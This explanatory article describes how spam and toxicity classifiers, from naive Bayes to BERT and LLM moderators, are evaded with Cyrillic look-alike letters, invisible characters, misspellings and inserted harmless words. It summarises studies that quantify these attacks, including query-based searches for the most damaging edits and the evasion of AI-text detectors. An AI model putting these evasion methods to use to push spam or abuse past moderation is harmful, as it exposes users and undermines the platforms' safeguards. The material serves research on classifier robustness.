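# Look-alike characters and inserted words that evade text classifiers, and what model attention reveals about them

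## How spam and toxicity classifiers read a message

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts incoming mail into spam, meaning unwanted messages sent in bulk, and ham, meaning legitimate mail. A toxicity classifier flags insulting or abusive comments on forums and social networks for removal or for a moderator to review. Someone whose message the classifier blocks can alter it and try again, for instance by swapping letters for look-alike characters from another alphabet or by adding harmless words. Such edits can get a message past the classifier even though people still read it as before. Many of today's classifiers are transformers, neural networks that use an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of a text, giving each part a numerical weight. Researchers can record these weights,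 which might show how an edit misled the model.

### Scores and thresholds

A verdict such as "spam" is usually based on a numerical score. Google's Perspective, for years the best-known toxicity service, returns a score between 0 and 1. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) describes the ends of the scale as "healthy" and "very toxic", and gives the underlying definition of a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The site's operator chooses a threshold and blocks comments that score above it.

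The choice of threshold matters a good deal. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano took 24 hostile comments, nearly all of which scored close to 1, and disguised the spelling of the offensive words in a thousand random ways per comment. In the milder of their two sets, the average score fell to around 0.5 or lower for 18 of the 24. Going by these averages, a site with a threshold of 0.5 would still have caught the other six, but a site with a threshold of 0.75 would have caught only one comment.

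A message's score margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. A message that scores 0.91 against a threshold of 0.5 has a margin of 0.41, so an edit has to lower the score by at least that much to change the verdict. Lowering the threshold widens the margin for every harmful message, but it also blocks more innocent ones. Precision and recall track this trade-off. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter blocks. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a system labels 233 messages as spam, 200 of them correctly, and misses another 51, so its precision is 0.86 and its recall is 0.80.

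### Adding up the evidence word by word

A filter might have to decide whether the message "free garden tickets today" is spam. Naive Bayes, the oldest statistical design still in wide use, treats the message as a bag of words, keeping track of which words occur and how often but ignoring their order. During training, the program calculates each word's share of all the words in known spam, and does the same for legitimate messages, called ham. The figures below are invented for illustration.

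| Word | Share of words in spam | Share of words in ham | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.020 | 0.002 | 10 | +2.30 |
| garden | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| tickets | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 | +1.10 |
| today | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 | 0 |

Bayes' rule combines these ratios with the prior odds, which reflect how common spam is before anyone looks at the text. If 40% of mail is spam, the prior odds are 40 to 60, with a logarithm of −0.41. The "naive" part is the assumption that, within each class, words occur independently of one another, which allows the model to multiply the ratios or, equivalently, to add their logarithms:

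log-odds of spam = log(P(spam) / P(ham)) + Σ log(P(word | spam) / P(word | ham))

Here the sum is −0.41 + 2.30 − 0.69 + 1.10 + 0 = 2.30, which corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 0.91. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the filter blocks the message.

Two details of the counting matter for evasion. A word that never appeared in one class during training would have a probability of zero there, and that single zero would cancel all the other evidence, so programmers usually add one to every count. The standard solution for a word that appeared nowhere in training, according to Jurafsky and Martin, is to drop it from the message. If the classifier dropped "free" from the example, the remaining evidence would balance exactly, the probability would be 0.5, and a filter that blocks only scores above 0.5 would let the message pass.

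Logistic regression also adds up weights, but where naive Bayes derives each weight from separate counts of spam and ham, logistic regression adjusts all the weights together until their sum separates the two classes of labelled examples as well as possible. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to a constant (the bias) to get a number z, the logit. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), then converts z to a value between 0 and 1. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) score a film review on six features, among them three positive words at a weight of 2.5 each and two negative words at −5.0 each. The total is 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable. A logit is a log-odds, like the sum in the naive Bayes example, so a score margin can also be measured on this scale. A threshold of 0.5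 corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the margin of the garden message is 2.30.

Classifiers can use features other than words. The open-source filter SpamAssassin, for example, checks whether the subject line is all capitals and what path the message took across the network. When the features are words, each one contributes a fixed amount regardless of the words next to it. A standard Bayesian filter therefore cannot take into account that "special" and "offers" appear together far more often in spam than in ordinary mail, as Bhowmick and Hazarika (2016) point out in *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*.

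### The same message in a transformer

A transformer lets neighbouring words change what a word contributes. Most classifiers of this kind descend from BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google.

A computer stores a message as a sequence of characters, each with its own number in the Unicode standard, called its code point. The letter "a" is U+0061 in every typeface, and the font determines its shape on the screen. Look-alike characters exploit the fact that a reader sees only the shape while the model receives only the code point.

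Next, a program called the tokenizer splits the characters into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The textbook chapter *Words and Tokens* explains a widely used method, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. In the toy text "set new new renew reset renew", the letters n and e appear together four times, so they merge first, and "ne" then merges with w. Common words end up as single tokens and rare ones as several. If the training text never included "lower", the tokenizer can still build it from "low" and "er". Small differences in spelling can change the split. For example, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o keeps "anyhow" as one token in the middle of a sentence but splits the capitalized "Anyhow" at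 the start of a sentence into "Any" and "how". BERT uses a related method with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and the four words of the garden message are common enough to remain whole.

BERT then adds a special summary token at the front and a separator at the end, so the message occupies six positions. Each position gets a vector called an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its place in the sequence, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second sentence, which matters only when the input is a pair.

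Attention comes next. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

For each position, the model computes three shorter vectors from the current one, using matrices learned in training. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a drawer and the value like the drawer's contents. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors, with one row for each position. To update a position, the model multiplies its query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. A larger total means a better match. The model then divides each total by the square root of dₖ, the length of a key, because long vectors tend to give large totals, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would greatly slow learning. The softmax function turns the totals into shares by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each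 result by the sum of the results. These shares, called attention weights, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The new vector is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares.

Suppose the summary token's query gives a scaled total of 2 with the key of "free", 1 with that of "tickets" and 0 with the other four. Softmax then assigns a weight of 0.52 to "free", 0.19 to "tickets" and 0.07 to each of the rest. Since the weights add up to 1, a position can gain weight only if others lose it.

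One such set of queries, keys and values is an attention head. The smaller BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all, and each head has its own weights from every position to every position. Even the garden message, with its six positions, yields 5,184 attention weights. After the heads of a layer have run, the model joins their outputs and passes each position through a small network. It also adds the input of each of these two steps back to the step's output, so that a word's original information can survive alongside what attention brings in. After a few layers, the vector at "tickets" holds some information from the whole message, because BERT, unlike the GPT family, lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

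A transformer classifier passes the summary token's final vector of 768 numbers to an added output layer, which has 1,536 weights when there are two classes. This layer produces one raw score for spam and one for ham, and softmax converts them to probabilities. With two classes, this is equivalent to applying the sigmoid to the difference between the raw scores. The last step is therefore a logistic regression on learned features instead of word counts, and the difference between the raw scores can be placed on the same log-odds scale as a word-count model's score.

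Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, mainly by selecting 15% of the tokens, hiding most of them, and having the model predict the originals. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples for a particular task, such as spam and ham messages, and adjusts all of the model's roughly 110 million parameters. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on Google's specialised hardware for the benchmarks in their paper. Before fine-tuning, the summary token's vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence.

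### Which designs are in use

Both designs are still in use, though there is better evidence of this in research than in live services. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write that classifiers of the logistic-regression type are often more accurate than naive Bayes and therefore more common, but that naive Bayes still has a role. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026), which uses text messages labelled by whether phone carriers blocked them, treats BERT's relatives DistilBERT and DeBERTaV3 as the established transformers and ModernBERT as a stronger successor. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) explains that small models persist alongside large language models because flagging spam is a bounded decision, which a specialised model can make in 10 to 70 milliseconds. A large language model takes half a second to five seconds and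 can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision.

The big mail providers' classifiers are proprietary, so it is harder to establish what they run. The classifier is also only one layer of defence. According to *Real-time and Zero-footprint Bag of Synthetic Syllables Algorithm for E-mail Spam Detection* (2025), most practical systems rely on signatures, which are fingerprints of known spam. These usually work well against the unsophisticated messages that make up about 90% of spam traffic. But a signature becomes available only some hours after a new campaign starts, and the remaining 10% of spam includes messages written individually for each recipient.

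Perspective, which *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity, closes on December 31, 2026. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Some of its users are turning to general language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support forum thread for the discussion software Discourse, one participant reports that customers already do the same job with a language-model feature that each community can adapt.

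### What counts as an evasion

An evasion is an edit that gets a message past a classifier that would otherwise block it, without changing how people read it. The meaning must stay the same because anyone can get a message past a filter by deleting everything objectionable in it. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) state these conditions formally. For a classifier F and an original text X, an altered text X′ qualifies if F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε, where Sim measures how similar the two texts are and ε is the minimum similarity allowed. They also require natural, grammatical language, and so criticize attacks that rely on misspelling. This seems too strict for spam and abuse, because a misspelled insult is still insulting. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) accept altered characters as long as a human reader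 could easily restore the original word.

Neither group could have people read every altered text, so in bulk tests a second model, a sentence encoder, scored the similarity instead. Jin and colleagues did have human judges check 100 sentences per task. Human checks are easy to skip, but a high success rate means little if nobody has confirmed that the altered messages are still readable.

The evasion success rate is the share of correctly classified messages that the classifier gets wrong after they are edited. Bespalov and colleagues start only with toxic texts that their target model catches, since the others already evade it. If a filter catches 900 of 1,000 harmful messages and 450 of those pass after editing, the rate is 450 out of 900, or 50%. Some papers instead report accuracy before and after the attack, and the success rate is then the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy.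 Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on a set of film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%, a success rate of 85%. Their attack needed an average of 1,134 queries to the model per review, and an attacker limited to ten queries should expect a much lower success rate.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker's access to a classifier determines how many queries they can make and what information they get back. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) distinguishes two cases. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure, parameters and training data, and can calculate which changes would move the score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit messages and observe the outputs.

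Classifiers differ in how much their outputs reveal to an attacker. In Jin and colleagues' black-box experiments, the attacker receives the model's confidence along with its verdict, and so can tell when an edit has shrunk the margin even if the verdict has not changed. Mail filters reveal less. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the large classifier-based systems do not tell senders why a message was or was not delivered. Spammers get around part of this by sending messages to their own "canary" accounts and checking what arrives, but they learn only whether each message was delivered.

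Attention weights are visible only with white-box access. A sender probing a commercial filter never sees them, but a researcher who fine-tunes an open model such as BERT on spam can record them all before and after editing a message.

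## What look-alike characters do to the text before the model reads it

A change to a message's spelling takes effect before a transformer computes any attention weights, because changing one code point usually changes the tokens the model receives.

### Characters that share a shape

Unicode has more than 150,000 characters, and many look almost the same as a character in another alphabet, often because the two scripts share an origin. The Latin "e" is U+0065, and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same in most fonts is U+0435.

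The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of these characters, known as confusables, alongside its report on security. According to *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), one list covers characters that are meant to have the same shape, and another covers characters that readers are likely to mix up even where the shapes differ slightly. Some of the resemblances are quite loose. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2023) drew on the confusables to match 23 of the 26 Latin letters with Cyrillic ones (all but f, l and z). The Cyrillic a, c, e, o and p look nearly identical to the Latin letters, but "n" is matched with "п" and "u" with "ц", which most readers would notice. If the font has no drawing for a rare character, the screen shows a placeholder box, which reveals the edit.

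Invisible characters have a code point but no shape or width. The zero-width space, U+200B, marks where software may break a line. Inside a word it leaves the display unchanged, but it stays in the stored text and reaches the classifier. Boucher and colleagues also describe control characters that reverse the displayed order of letters or hide a neighbouring letter. With these, the stored text can contain scrambled or extra letters while the reader sees the original sentence.

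A writer can misspell a word without special characters by doubling a letter, swapping two adjacent letters or typing a zero for an "o". The change is visible, but people usually still recognise the word.

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that swapping characters for visually similar ones substantially lowered the performance of language models on several tasks but affected human readers mildly or not at all. The paper attributes this gap to models representing characters as separate units, with no built-in information about which ones look alike. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested only edits, some of them invisible, that survived delivery by text message between real phones. Every anti-spam app, service and open model in the study was vulnerable to altered messages.

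### One word in two vocabularies

Suppose the sender of "free garden tickets today" replaces the first "e" in "free" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. An older classifier with a word-level vocabulary looks up each word by exact match in a fixed list. The altered word is not on the list, so the classifier either drops it or assigns it the one "unknown" entry that all missing words share. A misspelling has the same effect. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that seven letters can form about 8 billion strings, whereas a vocabulary often has no more than 50,000 words. A random change to a word therefore almost never produces another word on the list.

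A subword tokenizer can fall back on smaller pieces of a word. A toy version might learn from its training text to merge "e" with "e", then "f" with "r", then "fr" with "ee". These merges turn the normal word into a single token, "free". In the altered word, the first merge fails because the tokenizer never learned to join a Cyrillic "e" to a Latin one. The second still produces "fr", but the third fails because there is no "ee". The word ends up as three tokens, "fr" and two separate e's.

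| | Normal "free" | "free" with one Cyrillic letter |
|---|---|---|
| Code points | U+0066, U+0072, U+0065, U+0065 | U+0066, U+0072, U+0435, U+0065 |
| Word-level vocabulary | free | unknown |
| Subword tokenizer | free | fr, Cyrillic e, e |

This splitting of a familiar word into rare tokens is called fragmentation. A plain misspelling also fragments a word, but into more ordinary tokens. The toy tokenizer turns "frree" into "fr", "r" and "ee", which all occur in normal English words.

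Real tokenizers differ in how they treat the foreign letter. Boucher and colleagues explain that if the vocabulary contains the letter, the model uses an embedding that it learned from much less data, and if not, the model gets the unknown token. RoBERTa, a retrained relative of BERT, has a tokenizer that starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it can represent any character. The Cyrillic letter becomes two uncommon bytes. Invisible characters can break up a word in the same way, unless the tokenizer discards them first.

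### What is left of the evidence

A word-count model doesn't recognize a word once one of its letters has been swapped for a look-alike, so the swap has the same effect as deleting the word. In the naive Bayes filter from the previous section, altering "free" lets the message through. Altering "tickets" instead leaves a spam probability of 0.77, and the filter still blocks the message. Altering both lowers the probability to 0.25. The damage depends on which words the sender alters, and it cannot exceed the weight those words carried. The loss can be large when a few words carry most of the weight. In a 2026 study of SMS phishing, word-count models lost over 95% of their F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

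The trick can also fail when the altered spelling appeared in the training spam. If it occurred nine times there and never in an equally large collection of ham, adding one to each count gives a ratio of 10 to 1. That is as strong as the evidence from the normal spelling.

A transformer keeps part of the evidence even when the altered word never appeared in its training data. The fragments have their own embeddings, though these carry little of the meaning of "free". The intact words "garden tickets today" are more useful, because attention lets them shape the vectors at the fragments' positions and at the summary token. BERT's pretraining on predicting hidden words also helps it handle a sentence with a damaged word. The benefit depends on how much evidence the other words contain. A spam message that mentions a prize, a deadline and a claim code has plenty left after one word is altered,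 but a two-word insult has hardly any.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, give an example of a transformer that held up against altered text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on 4,459 text messages, and it classified 98.75% of the test messages correctly. They then altered a few spam messages in steps, first replacing some letters with digits, then adding stray spaces and finally a harmless closing phrase. In most cases the probability of spam stayed high, and none of the messages they showed went from spam to ham. The digits raised the spam probability of one message the filter had missed from near 0 to nearly 1, perhaps because odd spellings were themselves a sign of spam in the training data. The test used only a handful of messages and edits fixed in advance, so it is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against a sender who keeps trying until something works.

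### Searching for the words that matter

Some of the earliest evidence on a deployed system comes from tests of Perspective in February 2017, soon after its public demonstration page opened. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*) took nine hostile phrases that the page offered as examples and misspelled the offensive words or broke them up with punctuation or spaces. The phrases' scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%, so a filter with a 50% threshold would have let all nine through.

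Hosseini and colleagues tested only nine phrases, and they tried different edits until the score dropped. They also found that the system was somewhat robust to random changes in the offensive words. A second test in the paper helps explain why the successful edits had such a large effect. When the researchers added "not" to the phrases, which turns most of the insults into denials, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Much of the score evidently came from particular words, regardless of what the sentence meant, so it falls when those words become unrecognisable.

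Gao and colleagues automated the search with a program called DeepWordBug. It estimates how much each word matters by querying the classifier, for example by replacing the word with the unknown token and measuring how the score changes. Then it misspells the most important words with ordinary letters, not look-alikes. The researchers tested it on eight datasets, including a collection of spam and legitimate mail built around e-mails from the energy company Enron. The program could make up to 30 single-character edits per message, and the average message had 190 words.

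They attacked two neural networks of the generation before BERT. One read whole words from a fixed vocabulary and the other read single characters.

| Enron spam data | Word-level network | Character-level network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| After edits to randomly chosen words or characters | 67.8% | 85.5% |
| After DeepWordBug's most damaging edits | 25.8% | 75.4% |

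The same number of edits lowered the word-level network's accuracy far more than the character-level network's, as one would expect if a single wrong letter wipes out a whole word. In the character-level network's input, it damages only one of some 770 characters. The random edits lowered the word-level network's accuracy by almost a third of its original value on the spam data, but by no more than about a tenth on the other seven datasets, which cover topics such as news and product reviews.

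Accuracy also falls when the edits push legitimate mail into the spam class, so these figures are not evasion success rates. They do support the explanation above about unknown words. In a test on news articles, it also made little difference whether the program replaced, deleted or inserted a letter, because the network received the same unknown token each time. Enlarging the vocabulary from 5,000 to 20,000 words made little difference either.

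### Edits that nobody can see

A reader can spot DeepWordBug's misspellings. Boucher and colleagues looked for edits that don't change how the text is displayed, and tested look-alike characters, invisible characters, reorderings and deletions on eight systems. To test toxicity detection, they used 250 toxic sentences from Wikipedia discussions and IBM's open-source classifier. A search program tried different places for up to five edits per sentence, kept the versions that worked best and varied them further. It tested 32 candidates per round for at most ten rounds, or a few hundred queries per sentence.

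Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions reduced the classifier's performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, and Boucher and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the tokenizer ignores them. Invisible characters also had no effect on a DistilBERT model that labels emotions, although the other edits succeeded against it up to 79.2% of the time. A translation model published by Facebook was vulnerable to all four kinds of edit. The effect of invisible characters may therefore depend on a single cleaning step in the tokenizer. Perspective also lost accuracy in a smaller test with 50 sentences.

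One experiment compared attacks with and without access to the model's scores. The model labeled the relation between two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither, and a search program edited the text to force a particular label. About a third of attempts count as successes with no edits, because one of the three target labels is the correct one. With five edits, the search succeeded up to 80.0% of the time when it could see the model's probabilities and up to 79.6% when it saw only the label. So hiding scores gives a service almost no protection if it still allows hundreds of queries. A spammer who can send only a few test messages, and learns only whether each one arrived, is in a much weaker position than this program was.

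### What people actually write

Searches like these show what a classifier can be made to do, but not how people alter their own messages. Cooper and colleagues looked for real examples on Twitter, now X. They took the 41 words that American students had rated most offensive and generated every version with one letter replaced by a Cyrillic look-alike. Of the resulting 247 search terms, 156 returned tweets. After removing duplicates, they had 90,788 tweets from 31,878 accounts, posted between February 2009 and December 2022.

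The tweets contain about 17 Cyrillic or other non-Latin characters each, not counting emojis. That is at least 6% of the text, since tweets were then limited to 280 characters. The most common of these characters were the Cyrillic versions of e, o and a. In a random sample of 700 tweets, human annotators judged 92% to be in English, but Twitter's software had labelled only 21% as English and most of the rest as Czech, which does not use Cyrillic letters.

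The annotators classified 281 of the 700 tweets as hate speech. Cooper and colleagues ran the whole sample through seven open-source transformer models trained to detect it, and measured the results by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. The seven models had F1 scores between 0.04 and 0.52 on the tweets as posted, and between 0.59 and 0.71 after the researchers replaced the look-alikes with Latin letters. The worst model found about six of the 281 hateful tweets as posted, a recall of 0.02, and about 135 with the Latin letters restored.

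The comparison is fair because the tweets and models are the same in both conditions and only the characters differ. Even with normal letters, though, the models were mediocre. For four of the seven, more than 40% of the tweets they flagged were not hate speech. Look-alikes caused much of the failure on this sample, but not all of it. The dataset can't be used to estimate how common the practice is, because the search could only find tweets with a Cyrillic letter in one of 41 words.

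Other evidence suggests that only a minority of people use look-alikes. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences that people had written online. Their program groups words that sound the same, using a method related to the old Soundex code, which gives "Smith" and "Smyth" the same label, S530. Within each group, it keeps the spellings that are only a letter or so apart. The collection shows that people stretch words ("diiirty"), hyphenate them ("de-pres-sion"), capitalise part of them to make a point, or respell them by ear.

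Le and colleagues then checked what percentage of the spellings that attack programs produce for offensive words appear in 34 million comments on news sites. The figure was 0.27% for DeepWordBug, 0.13% for VIPER (the program from *Text Processing Like Humans Do*), and 55.7% for their own method. Their method has an advantage here because it copies from human writing.

The human spellings were still effective. Le and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks (toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying) and attacked 200 texts per task, three times. Their program replaced the most important words with spellings that people had used, and its evasion success rate was 71% to 82% against BERT and 78% to 93% against RoBERTa. A version of DeepWordBug that used look-alikes reached 50% to 68% against BERT and 38% to 52% against RoBERTa. These results suggest that laboratory attacks do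 not exaggerate what ordinary misspelling can achieve.

In the same experiment, VIPER, which mostly adds accents to letters, had a success rate of 99% to 100% against RoBERTa but only 1% to 13% against BERT. The test used the uncased version of BERT, whose tokenizer first converts text to lower case and strips accents, so it removed most of VIPER's edits before the text reached the model. Research from 2025 also found that a classifier's vulnerability depends on the family of tokenizer it uses. Salman and colleagues cite earlier work in which the tokenizer mattered more than architecture or size in determining whether an edit that fools one model also fools another.

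### Which characters matter, and how many

Chinese allows a different kind of disguise, because many characters consist of parts that are characters themselves. A writer can split 加 ("add") into 力 and 口, or go further and replace those parts with the Japanese letters カ and ロ, which look almost the same. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to test 12 general-purpose language models as moderators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The models had to label texts as hostile, abusive, benign or dependent on context. There were 176,916 comparisons between altered texts and their unaltered versions. To check that the disguises were readable, two people tried to identify 572 altered characters without context, and 99% of their answers were correct.

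The models kept 75.7% of their correct decisions after the text was altered. The share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of acceptable texts they wrongly labelled harmful rose by 4.7 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 points, so the edits must also have corrected many wrong decisions. Some of these changes are probably noise from borderline cases, since the models correctly labelled only about 65% of the unaltered texts in a smaller, balanced part of the benchmark.

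Wang and colleagues also varied which words they altered. They marked the words the correct label depended on, then altered only those words, only the rest of the text, or both.

| Part of the text altered | Share of correct decisions kept |
|---|---|
| Only the surrounding text | 81.6% |
| Only the decisive words | 77.3% |
| Both | 68.3% |

Damaging the decisive words hurts accuracy more than damaging other words, as it does in a word-count model. But the models also lost nearly a fifth of their correct decisions when every decisive word was intact, which fits the idea that how a transformer processes a word depends on its neighbours. That context can help the model handle a damaged word, but it can also cause errors when the neighbours are damaged.

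The benchmark also tested the models on images of the text. With typed text, the models kept 76.2% of their correct decisions when the disguise borrowed symbols from other scripts and 83.6% when it split Chinese characters into their parts. With images, the order reversed, with 80.7% for borrowed symbols and 78.1% for split characters. An image shows the model the shape of a borrowed symbol, which its code point does not. Images do not solve the problem, because the models also misread some of them.

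The detection of AI-written text, an analogous task, shows most clearly how the damage grows with the number of swaps. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) replaced a growing share of the characters in machine-written English texts with look-alikes and recorded how often a RoBERTa-based detector classified the result as human-written. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the chance that a five-letter word contains at least one swap, assuming that swaps fall at random.

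| Characters swapped | Average swaps per text | Evasion success rate | Average detector score | Five-letter words hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 | 23% |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 | 41% |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 | 56% |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 | 67% |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 | 83% |

The effect rises quickly and then levels off at about 41%. Creanga and Dinu attribute the evasions to common tokens turning into rare or unknown ones, but they do not explain the plateau. It probably occurs partly because swaps increasingly land in words that already contain one. The first swap in a word breaks up the familiar token, and a second only rearranges the fragments. At a swap rate of 20%, two thirds of five-letter words already contain a swap.

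That cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of damaged words keeps climbing from 56% to 83% while the evasion rate hardly moves. At every swap rate, the average score is almost equal to the share of texts the detector still caught. At 10%, for example, it caught 68% of the texts and the average score was 0.682. One would expect this if nearly every text scored close to 0 or close to 1. Extra swaps, then, flip some texts from caught to missed rather than lowering all the scores together. Most of the texts that flip do so by the time 15% of the characters have changed, and about 59% of all texts do not flip at any rate tested.

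For those texts, the detector seems to return "machine-written" even when most words are in fragments. It leans towards that label in general, since it also applied it to 76.3% of human-written academic abstracts. Once a text is mostly rare fragments, its score probably depends on this lean and on features the swaps don't change, such as punctuation and sentence length, and more fragments add nothing new. A spam filter that tends to label unfamiliar input as legitimate could level off much higher than 41%, while one trained to associate odd characters with spam could level off much lower.

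## How inserted harmless words outweigh the harmful ones

A sender can also leave the harmful words unchanged and add harmless words around them, a technique called benign insertion. This adds evidence that the message is legitimate ("ham"), whereas look-alike characters can only remove evidence that it is spam. The sender can add as much text as readers will tolerate.

### Weak words in large numbers

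Suppose a word-count filter gives a message log-odds of +4.0, a spam probability of 98%. The sender appends harmless words, each with a weight of −0.25. Such a word is close to neutral, about 78% as common in spam as in ham. Sixteen of them add up to −4.0 and cancel the original score.

| Harmless words added | Log-odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.0 | 98% |
| 4 | +3.0 | 95% |
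| 8 | +2.0 | 88% |
| 12 | +1.0 | 73% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | −1.0 | 27% |

Each word lowers the log-odds by 0.25, but the first four lower the probability by only three percentage points, while the thirteenth to sixteenth lower it by 23. The number of words a sender needs is the score margin divided by the words' average strength. If the filter blocked only messages above a probability of 0.9, eight words would be enough. With words as strong as "garden" in the earlier example, at −0.69 each, the sender would need six to reach 50%.

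In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filters, played down this trick. As Bhowmick and Hazarika summarise his argument, it takes many innocent words to outweigh one incriminating word, and the most innocent ones, such as the names of a recipient's friends or terms from their job, differ from person to person, so a spammer has no way of knowing them. The argument is weaker for a filter that thousands of people share than for one that learns from a single person's mail, because the shared filter's innocent words have to be common to many people.

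### Guessing good words and testing for them

Wittel and Wu tested word insertion on two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004). They trained the filters on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They then took one short spam message that both filters caught and added between 10 and 400 random words, repeating this 1,000 times for each number of added words. The words came either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words with the spam-like ones removed. The simulated sender got no feedback from the filter. SpamBayes can label a message spam, ham (legitimate) or "unsure", and its verdicts per 1,000 messages shifted as follows.

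| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Adding the original message to SpamBayes's training data helped only a little. With 100 common words, 735 of the 1,000 versions still passed as ham.

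CRM114 caught every altered message, and the common words pushed its median score further towards spam. Wittel and Wu suggest that the added words may have formed sequences that CRM114 counted as bad. If so, scoring sequences of words could help protect a filter, because a random string of common words contains few sequences that also occur in normal mail. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two filters also learned differently, with CRM114 training only on messages it had got wrong, and the results come from a single spam message.

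A year later, Lowd and Meek used much more data in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and tested them on 10,000 newer ones. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attribute partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then worked out how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

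Some simulated senders had no access to the filter and could only guess which words it treated as harmless. Others could send test messages and learn whether the filter blocked each one. These senders started with a message that the filter only just blocked, then looked for single words that would get it through when added.

| Where the words came from | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression |
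|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | 0 | never enough | never enough |
| Words most frequent in general English | 0 | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much more frequent in general English than in spam | 0 | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First good words found by testing | 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found by testing | 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Most mail was spam by then, and much of it already contained random words, so the filters had learned to associate those words with spam. In Wittel and Wu's test, random words made messages look less like spam to SpamBayes, probably because its training mail was different. A word that helps a message pass one filter can therefore make another filter more likely to block it.

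The logistic regression filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but a sender who could test words needed only about a third as many to beat it as to beat naive Bayes. Its weights were more extreme, and adding its single best word moved the median blocked message 63% of the way to getting through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. They expected an even stronger penalty to reduce the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail.

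Lowd and Meek think that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million messages delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

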